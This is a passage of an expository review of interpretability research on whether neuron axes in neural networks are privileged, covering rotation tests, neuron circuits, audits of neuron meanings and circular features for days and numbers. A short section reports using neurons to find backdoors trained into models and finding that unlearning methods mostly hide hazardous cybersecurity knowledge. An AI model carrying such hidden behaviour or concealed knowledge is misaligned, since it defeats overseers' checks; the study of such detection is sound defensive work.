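Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues extended the comparison to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025; full study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). They found consistent axes across individuals, across artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and artificial networks that handle the same sense. The networks had no information about which categories matter to people, so the agreement doesn't require faces or food to be especially important to humans.

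Khosla and colleagues report that the native axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than rotated axes, and that they improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. If a layer gives each of 100 features its own unit, a later neuron needs one connection to read a feature, but about 100 after a random rotation. The advantage in generalisation must depend on the constraints, because a linear readout that can use any weights can compensate for the rotation.

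In brain scanner data, each axis corresponds to a voxel, a small volume of tissue containing many neurons. If neurons kept their tuning but were scattered at random through the tissue, each voxel would average over unrelated neurons and lose most of its selectivity. Consistent voxel axes therefore reflect both how single neurons respond and how brains group similar neurons together.

*Invariant inter-subject relational structures in the human visual cortex* (2024) compared electrode contacts at corresponding anatomical sites in different people and found that their tuning was only weakly similar, and extremely weakly so at fine resolution. Matching by response profile can find a counterpart at any location, so the same axes may recur in different brains at different positions.

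Using a measure that is sensitive to axes can also change which model of the brain looks best. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. When a linear regression predicted each voxel from all of a model's units, the convolutional networks and transformers did about equally well, and their predictions were similarly good for three different visual pathways. Under soft matching, the convolutional networks fitted the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than the transformers did, and all the classifiers fitted this pathway better than the other two.

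### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the corresponding test in November 2026 on 12 language models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba families, ranging from 124 million to about 3 billion parameters. Mamba isn't a transformer, but it also has a residual stream. In every model, the units were the coordinates of this stream, where the native axes should in theory have no special role.

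They compared each model with three kinds of target: another language model, human brain activity and linguistic features. For each target unit, they used one set of stimuli to find the model unit with the highest correlation, ignoring its sign, and then measured that pair's correlation on different stimuli. The second set is essential because the best of many candidates will correlate with the target by chance. With 376 sentences for matching and 768 candidate units, the best match for a target unrelated to all of them would typically still have a correlation of about 0.17. On new sentences, that correlation would average zero.

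The procedure lets several target units share a partner, a practice Khosla and Williams criticised. That matters little here, since the test compares a model with a rotated version of itself, which has the same number of units. De Varda and colleagues averaged the results over ten random rotations and over the models' layers.

| Target | Native score minus rotated score | Comparisons in which the native axes did better |
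|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Inflection of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

When each of the other language models was paired with Pythia-160M, the average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full rotation. A second copy of Pythia-160M, trained from a different random seed, had the highest correlation with the first, at 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it reduced the others. The special role of the axes therefore does not depend on a shared architecture.

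The brain data came from people reading sentences in a scanner. The target units were voxels in the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of invented words. The correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (about 27%) in the other. Noise in the scans explains only part of why these correlations are low. Repeated measurements of the selected voxels correlated at only 0.089 and 0.131 on average, but a perfect predictor could still reach correlations of roughly 0.48 and 0.56 with the average of three repetitions.

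The linguistic targets ranged from whether an invented word had the right ending to how strongly people associate a word with taste or touch. Among the grammatical targets, the native axes seemed to have a larger advantage for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural rules, such as which noun a word like "herself" can refer to. The advantage also appeared throughout the models' depth. The average difference was positive in all 32 combinations of four depths and eight targets, and statistically significant in 28.

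### Sparse readouts and the course of training

De Varda and colleagues next examined what distinguishes the native basis by fitting a linear readout for each linguistic feature and measuring the kurtosis of its weights, which is high when a few units have much larger weights than the rest. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native basis than after random rotations.

They suggest that a sparse readout could keep computations from interfering with one another, but they did not test this. They also fitted the readouts themselves, from outside the model. A researcher may be able to read a feature from relatively few units even if the model's later layers don't, and showing that those layers do would require intervening on the units.

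To find out when native axes begin to match better between models than rotated ones, they compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, rotating the axes reduced the match by 0.003 on average, which was not significantly different from zero. By the end, it reduced the match by 0.014. The largest increase in this effect came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

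The models' increasing similarity does not fully explain this growth. In the larger models, the unit-by-unit match peaked within the first 2,000 steps, then dropped and only partly recovered, while the advantage of the native axes kept growing. Unlike the unit-by-unit match, the similarity of the models' geometry rose throughout training in the two largest sizes.

Adam's separate scaling of each weight is one possible cause. De Varda and colleagues propose that a coordinate of the stream might take on the tuning of a few MLP neurons that write strongly to it. Those neurons do have an elementwise non-linearity, and Yamins and Nayebi's theorems predict that they can converge. The outlier coordinates are a less likely explanation for the late growth, because in Pythia-410m the three largest were already in place after about 4,000 steps.

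### A small average effect

The differences are consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of shared variance, and one of 0.25 to about 6%. In the artificial layer of fifty mixed pairs, where every unit carried two features, the corresponding correlations were 0.71 and 0.27. The p-values are a poor measure of the size of the differences, because with 12 models the test gives its smallest possible p-value, 0.0005, whenever all 12 differences are positive, however slight. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because four of the models are versions of GPT-2 and every comparison between language models involves Pythia-160M.

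An average can also hide a lot of variation among units. If 5% of the target units had a partner with a correlation of 0.65 in the native basis and 0.25 after a rotation, and the others were unaffected, the average difference would be 0.02, about what De Varda and colleagues found. The average would be the same if every unit's correlation were 0.02 higher in the native basis. The averages don't show which is the case, although the two have very different consequences for anyone who wants to study single units.

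Each sentence was represented by the mean activity over nearly all its tokens, which may make the effect look smaller than it is. If a unit responds to only one token in a 12-token sentence, averaging divides its signal by 12 but independent noise by only about 3.5. The test is therefore better suited to units that follow the topic of a sentence than to units that respond to a particular word or punctuation mark. The differences were among the larger ones for ratings of single words, where activity was averaged over only that word's tokens, although the targets were also different.

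De Varda and colleagues left out the first token, and the last token if it was punctuation or a special token, because extreme activity at these tokens inflated the results. Rotation tests are sensitive to such extremes. If one of 100 coordinates has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1, about half the variance of a typical rotated axis comes from that one coordinate. The rotated axes then match most targets badly, even if the native axes carry nothing of interest.

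### The best rotation as a ceiling

Random rotations provide a floor for the match. To estimate a ceiling, De Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation Q* that gave the highest score. They wrote it as Q* = exp(S), with S skew-symmetric so that Q* is always a rotation, and adjusted S by gradient descent, starting from the native basis. They fitted the rotation on one set of stimuli and tested it on another.

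The best rotation beat the native basis for every model and every target. For the linguistic features, it reached average correlations between 0.59 and 0.78, far above the native scores. The gap was smaller for the brain data. When De Varda and colleagues included all the voxels in the language network, the correlations in the two experiments were 0.037 and 0.036 after a random rotation, 0.044 and 0.047 in the native basis, and 0.057 and 0.067 after the best rotation. The native basis therefore scored about a third of the way from the random rotation to the best one. They call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning that the axes are neither arbitrary nor the best available.

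For linguistic features, this ceiling may be too demanding. If the target is a single feature, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, the search only has to point one axis in the direction that best predicts it. The score then measures how well a linear readout can recover the feature. It would be high even if the model had its own consistent set of axes that did not include grammaticality.

De Varda and colleagues found that one rotation shared across all 16 feature tasks did almost as well as a separate rotation for each. But the tasks contain only 23 targets, and the models have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so most of the shared rotation's axes are left unconstrained. The test shows that better axes exist for these features, but not that the model would be easier to understand along the remaining axes.

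The ceiling is a fairer standard for the comparison between models, where every unit of the other model is a target. The estimate of the ceiling could be too low here, because a rotation of 768 axes has nearly 300,000 adjustable numbers and the researchers had only a few hundred sentences to fit them. A search that starts from the native basis may also stop before it finds the best rotation.

In vision and hearing, the native axes come much closer to this ceiling. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language requires each hidden state to serve many purposes at once, which would favour mixing. But the layers also differ, because convolutional networks usually apply a non-linearity to each unit, while the coordinates of a language model's residual stream have none. Applying the same test to MLP neurons would help separate the effect of language from the effect of the layer.

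### Separate networks with unrelated frames

Other studies have found that independently trained networks represent the same concepts in unrelated coordinates. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the principal components of separate training runs show the same clusters in nearly the same arrangement, but the solutions are "coordinatewise incompatible". Oskin found an average angle of about 90 degrees between the concepts of two small transformers.

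We would expect two networks to have incompatible coordinates even if every unit in one had an exact counterpart in the other. Nothing in training puts the counterpart of unit 1 in position 1, so feeding one network's activity directly into the other would fail until someone reordered the units. The matching score pairs each unit with its best partner in any position, so the order doesn't affect it. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* itself notes that features in convolutional networks partly match one to one.

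Oskin's measurement is harder to reconcile, because he first aligned the two models by their output-token directions. If one model were a reordered or otherwise rotated copy of the other, this step would undo the change and the angle would be zero, since the output directions rotate with the rest of the stream. His result therefore does not depend on the native axes. It shows that intermediate concepts lie in different directions relative to the outputs in the two models, but their units could still have somewhat similar response profiles.

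An agreement as weak as the one De Varda and colleagues measured could also easily go undetected in an average angle, particularly given the noise in Oskin's method. An average angle of 89 degrees instead of 90 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.017. De Varda and colleagues could detect the agreement because they searched for each unit's best partner and averaged over hundreds of units, ten rotations and 12 models.

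## Studies of individual neurons in language models

In the residual stream, where no non-linearity acts on individual coordinates, the native axes had only a small advantage over random ones. MLP neurons should be a better place to look for meaningful units, because each has its own non-linearity. Yet most interpretability researchers had given up on them by about 2023, and some began to return to them only at the end of 2025.

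### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Shone and Dunlap list three observations behind the change. Single neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, a concept's representation seems to change between layers, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once.

Several studies from 2023 added to the pessimism about interpreting individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a feature from only a few neurons, and reported many neurons that respond to unrelated things. OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation for each neuron of the much smaller GPT-2, then checked how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Cammarata, who started that project, recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded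 that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. A rater scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

Many researchers then switched to sparse autoencoders and similar learned dictionaries, but they rarely checked how much these tools improved on neurons in later analyses.

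### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. The paper studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The measure m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs.

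To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues set every unit outside it to its average activity and measured m again. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 5 points, the averaged model by 1 and the circuit by 4.6, the faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. They also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. The same formula should then give a value near 0, since the rest of the model should not be able to do the task without the circuit.

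Testing every possible circuit would take far too long, so they scored each unit's influence on m and kept the highest-scoring units. The usual scoring method, integrated gradients, compares the sentence with a counterfactual one, such as "The parent". It multiplies the change in a unit's activity by the unit's average effect on m, estimated at several points between the two activity levels. This method is noisy in deep models.

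Their alternative, RelP, makes the network linear for one input at a time by treating the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and the multiplier inside each neuron's non-linearity as constants. A unit's score is then the change in its activity times the gradient of m in this linear network. Where the network multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient would credit each with 6, or 12 in total. Halving credits each with 3, so the credits add up to the actual output. RelP only selects the units, and the faithfulness test uses the original model.

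With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, the neuron circuits were no larger than the SAE circuits. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results in both directions of the test. Neurons also did well when selected using only the original sentences, without counterfactuals. Results from two Gemma 2 models gave further support.

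The comparison between neurons and MLP outputs bears most directly on whether the choice of axes matters. An MLP layer's output is a linear function of its neurons' activity, so both kinds of circuit describe the same contribution to the residual stream in different coordinates. The neuron circuits are 100 times smaller, which suggests that the choice of coordinates matters. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons have an elementwise non-linearity and the outputs don't. The comparison isn't a random-rotation control, because a layer has more neurons than outputs and the trained weights that mix them aren't random. Searching for circuits after randomly rotating the neuron activations would be a cleaner test.

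The match with SAE features suggests that a compact circuit for this task can be found without a learned dictionary, but it doesn't show that the 200 neurons have clear meanings.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used RelP to find 257 influential neurons for the Dallas question, picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activity of each group by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions, adjusting one neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state.

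This is causal evidence that some single neurons have a recognisable role. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Some descriptions also fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'".

### Rereading an image classifier

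Cammarata believes that the field misread its first evidence against treating individual neurons as features. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and in particular from a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese account of his essay, he re-examined the neuron's connections and the images that most activate it, and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, rounded shapes suppress it.

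With a flexible enough vocabulary, one can find a label that fits almost any two things, so a label that covers cats and cars is weak evidence by itself. The foxes, flames and rounded shapes are better evidence, because they show that the label also fits cases other than the cats and cars it was meant to explain.

Cammarata also withdraws an example he helped make famous. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing the car feature in this combination so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

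Hardly any neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had an obvious meaning, which made it the hardest layer to explain. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design and to visualisation tools that made the neurons look more muddled than they were. He retrained the network with modern improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally interpretable.

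He used the smaller versions to test superposition's prediction that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated features together. Instead, the neurons came to represent broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. DeepTech describes an extreme case in which he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The original layer had neurons for curves at particular angles, while the reduced layer had neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings.

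These results are compatible with the toy models of superposition, whose features were mostly independent. A network cannot merge independent features into a useful broader category, so it can only drop them or let them overlap. Kinds of car have a lot in common, so a network may lose little by using a single neuron for all of them. Cammarata's experiments suggest that the features of natural images are often related in this way. The experiments did not compare neurons with rotated axes, but earlier work on AlexNet found that a rotation removed most of the units that matched human visual categories.

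### Counting neurons with one job

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. They found similar results in models with trillions of parameters.

A neuron has two poles because most current language models use gated neurons. With input x and two weight vectors g and u, the activation is

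a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, close to zero for very negative numbers and close to its input for large positive ones. The first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can activate strongly in either direction. The poles are these two directions.

The 90% is a share of poles, not neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only 81% of neurons, and even then the two jobs could be unrelated. The antipodal pairs in the toy models of superposition, for example, have one feature at each end of a single unit and would count as two clean poles.

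The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Without this history, the texts that activate the neuron would look arbitrary. He calls the pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining cases that look polysemantic. One could also say the neuron now has two jobs, detecting a spelling and detecting an idea. Cammarata accepts that the percentage changes with such choices, and thinks why things share a neuron matters more than the count.

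Another such choice is how to treat weak activations. One neuron's strongest activations concern the *Titanic*, while weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also reported unrelated jobs for this neuron. The tool used only the preceding text, so it did not detect that the neuron often activates just before the word "boat". When Cammarata examined some small sets of neurons more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

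Examining only strong activations can also make rotated units look clean. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each of which fires with a strength of 10 on its own 1% of inputs and is otherwise silent. After a random rotation, each unit responds to all 100 kinds of input, typically with a strength of about 1, but its largest response, about 2.5, is to one kind. Someone who examined only the 1% of inputs that activate the unit most strongly would conclude that it responds to a single kind of input, although that kind accounts for only about 6% of its squared activity. The images that Szegedy and colleagues found along random directions looked coherent for a similar reason.

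If the 90% estimate holds up, people and AI agents can describe most neurons. It can't show that neurons are better than other axes, because the audits did not apply the same standard to random mixtures of neurons. The 1.7% figure from 2023 is not a suitable baseline either, because the two studies used different models, tools and criteria, as DeepTech points out.

### Removing the weak activations

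The companion study by Tigges and colleagues relies less on judgements about meaning. They first measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, needs for each token. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by only 2.9%.

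This result depends on the axes. A random rotation makes the coordinates of an activity vector roughly Gaussian, and the largest 7.8% of Gaussian coordinates contain only about 38% of the total squared activity. The same ablation in rotated axes would therefore delete more than 60% of the squared activity. That would probably raise the loss by far more than 2.9%, but squared activity is only a rough guide to the effect on loss, so finding the size of the increase would require an experiment.

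These sparsity figures all came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token passes through the whole of each MLP layer. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

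| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from the budget, because larger models have a lower loss to begin with, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a stricter limit in absolute terms. But a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would still have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one were easy to interpret.

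The dense models also weaken the argument that sparsity shows the neuron axes are privileged. If coordinates are Gaussian, the largest 37.9% of them contain about 86% of the squared activity, so the smallest Gemma 3 model might tolerate a similar ablation in rotated axes. It is hard to say how much the neurons contribute without running the test in both the neuron axes and rotated axes.

The figure of 92.2% also excludes the neurons in the shared experts. Each layer of the Qwen model has one shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. inneratom-ai calculates that, with these neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share that must be kept for the same loss to 12%.

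In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron in an expert seems very selective when measured only on the tokens that the router sends to it, but the router has already sorted those tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

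### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues next asked whether each neuron has one role or several. They judged this mainly by how the network uses the neuron rather than by whether the texts that activate it resemble one another. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it. They then grouped these small circuits into clusters, which they call modes.

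Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but that even these have only a few modes.

A clustering method can find clear groups in data that have none, as it did in the simulated cortical neurons of Posani and colleagues. Tigges and colleagues include a suitable comparison in their analysis of modes, a set of random directions. A random direction mixes thousands of neurons, so its activations should come from many different circuits. If it had as few modes as a neuron, the small number would reflect the method rather than the neurons. Tigges and colleagues conclude from this part of the study that neurons are atomic units of computation.

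In their other tests, AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of what it does. Another model then used this description to predict the neuron's behaviour. It told passages that activate the neuron apart from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text is a fairly easy test of a neuron's description, because a vague description such as "place names in the American West" would rule out most random passages even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. DeepTech reports a harder test from Cammarata's essay, which used 200 randomly chosen neurons. Agents wrote new examples that should activate each neuron and closely related examples that should not. Where the researchers could evaluate the descriptions, 76% of the examples that should activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of those that should not.

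Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the description captures the neuron's function. They removed a neuron, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description, token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage they estimated such a replacement could repair at best. A description that matched the topics that activate the neuron most strongly, but missed what the neuron contributes to the rest of the network, should do much worse.

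Agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is an impressive predictive result, because the descriptions had to generalize beyond the examples they were based on. But it tests only the strongest activations, where even a rotated unit can look coherent.

Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are also the ones that matter most, because neurons have most of their effect on later layers when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range across inputs. For a unit with Gaussian activity, these extremes would contain only about a third of the squared activity. The comparison is loose because effect and squared activity are different quantities, but it suggests that ignoring weak activations loses less for a neuron than for a random direction.

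The results may also depend on the texts used for testing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that people want interpretability mainly to anticipate a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks whether the descriptions still work there. The essay proposes testing them on random strings of words, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It suggests comparing predictions based on the descriptions with what a person could guess from the prompt alone.

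This concern has a precedent. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. A rare mode, like the one for tornadoes in the Colorado neuron, could matter more in some unusual kind of text than in ordinary text.

### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap instead examine what each neuron contributes to the model's output. A neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector w to the residual stream, and only the size and sign of that multiple can vary. A neuron that responds to unrelated texts therefore pushes the model in the same direction, or the opposite one, every time.

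They interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can seem less interpretable when judged by what activates it. For example, an automated description of when their "John" neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

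This result covers only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time. A neuron with one concept at w and an unrelated one at −w would contribute only one of them in any given case. The 1% is also not directly comparable with Cammarata's 2–4%, because the 1% describes single contributions and the 2–4% describes poles.

Random mixtures of neurons would probably do worse. If a rotation Q turns the neurons' axes, new unit i writes the vector

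w′ᵢ = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼwⱼ,

a blend of the vectors of all the neurons in the layer. Such a blend is unlikely to have one recognisable meaning when the layer has thousands of neurons with different ones. This is a reasonable expectation rather than a measurement, and applying the J-lens to random blends would be a simple way to test it.

Another finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. This addresses the worry that representations change from layer to layer, but it doesn't favour neurons over mixtures of neurons. If each neuron's output vector keeps its meaning in later layers, a weighted sum of those vectors should largely keep its meaning too. The result is evidence that the layers share a frame of reference in the residual stream.

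Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before the model answered a factual question wrongly. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Facts are thus distributed over many individually meaningful neurons, which is closer to the "microfeatures" of Hinton and colleagues than to a single neuron per fact or an arbitrary pattern.

### Neurons as detectors and controls

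In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful without further training. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and the J-lens interpretation of their output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

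One would expect this result if neurons are good axes but not the best ones. A trained classifier can combine many units with weights fitted to the task, while a single neuron is limited to a direction the model learned in its own training.

Neurons did better at steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. The vectors that neurons write worked about as well as vectors from trained methods. This may be because the model itself adds a neuron's vector to the stream, so later layers already respond to it.

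Studying neurons also helped to find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, such as a backdoor, which stays hidden until a certain trigger appears. The further training (fine-tuning) that created these behaviours reused functions the neurons already had. Shone and Dunlap used the same approach to examine "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

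These applications are good evidence that neurons can be practical tools. They are weaker evidence on whether the axes are privileged, because the studies compared neurons with search methods and trained directions instead of random directions. A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and an equally large set of random directions would also contain some that detect harmful text better than chance.

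### The dispute over "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata's essay attracted much more attention than most work on interpretability, and some researchers thought it claimed too much. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' internal processes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture.

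Potts's description fit the essay better than it fits the research as a whole, because Tigges and colleagues published their ablations and description tests three weeks later. The 90% estimate is still based on preliminary audits. A labelling study announced by inneratom-ai would be the first outside test of it.

Hilton's figure is compatible with the 90%, because knowing what a neuron responds to is different from knowing how neurons together produce an answer. Arora and colleagues show how large the difference can be in their study of how models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They measured the connections among the 1,000 most influential neurons, and each example could have up to 500,000 connections. Keeping about 100,000 of them gave a faithfulness of just over 80%. Arora and colleagues say that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret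 easily.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes as a compromise that typical models close to full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would create so much interference that the burden of correcting it would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites a decomposition of a model's weights into separate components, in which the MLP layers had fewer active components than neurons.

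If that is right, researchers may need learned dictionaries for the stream but not for the neurons. However, a layer can have few components without each having its own neuron, as the layer of fifty mixed pairs shows. Features also shared neurons in the small network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained, so interference does not always prevent superposition in neurons.

According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

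## Circles, helices and other multidimensional features in language models

Most studies of neurons and directions assume that a feature is one-dimensional, so a single number gives its strength. Some properties seem to need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, come in a fixed order that starts again after Sunday, and a single direction cannot represent both the order and the repetition.

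### Adding days by turning a circle

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day k on a circle at the angle 2πk/7:

c(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

Neighbouring days on the circle are about 51 degrees apart, including Sunday and Monday. If c(k) is the position of day k and R is the matrix that rotates the circle by one day, then c(k + m) = Rᵐc(k). For example, Friday is at 206 degrees. Adding five days rotates it by 257 degrees to 463, which is the same position as 103 degrees, where Wednesday is.

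One coordinate is not enough. Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 along the first axis. Some other directions in the plane give all seven days different values, but moving forward a day then raises the value at some points of the week and lowers it at others.

In a language model, the circle would lie in a plane within the residual stream. If the columns of V are two perpendicular directions of length 1 in that plane, the stream contains Vc(k), and the operation VRᵐVᵀ adds m days. Rotating the axes by Q changes V to QV, and

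(QV)Rᵐ(QV)ᵀ(QV)c(k) = QVRᵐc(k) = QVc(k + m).

The circle keeps its shape and the calculation gives the same day. R moves the activity from one day to another, while Q only changes the coordinates that describe it.

This calculation treats m as fixed. If the text supplies both numbers, the model has to combine two angles, as in the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. A linear map cannot multiply two inputs, so this step needs a non-linear part of the network.

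### A search for features that cannot be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for multidimensional features without choosing them in advance. To distinguish these from combinations of simpler features, they call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while dog breeds might have separate directions that are never active together. A continuous circle is irreducible because each coordinate limits the values the other can take under any rotation of the axes.

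Real features rarely fit this definition exactly, so the paper uses two graded scores, neither of which depends on the native axes. One is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations, and the other is the largest share of points that lie close to any one line.

To find candidate multidimensional features, researchers grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and examined the activity each group reconstructed. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

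They then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the day's token, they replaced that day's point on the circle with another day's point and set the rest of the layer's activity to its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing all of the layer's activity with its activity for the other day. When they moved the point inside or outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the center.

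A model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems and 10 of the 144 month problems, about as many as guessing would get. The interventions also do not show how the capable models do the addition, since these models would read the starting day from the circle whether they then added by rotating it or by some other method.

### Numbers as a line and several circles

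Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related structure for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe a number *a* with nine functions: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

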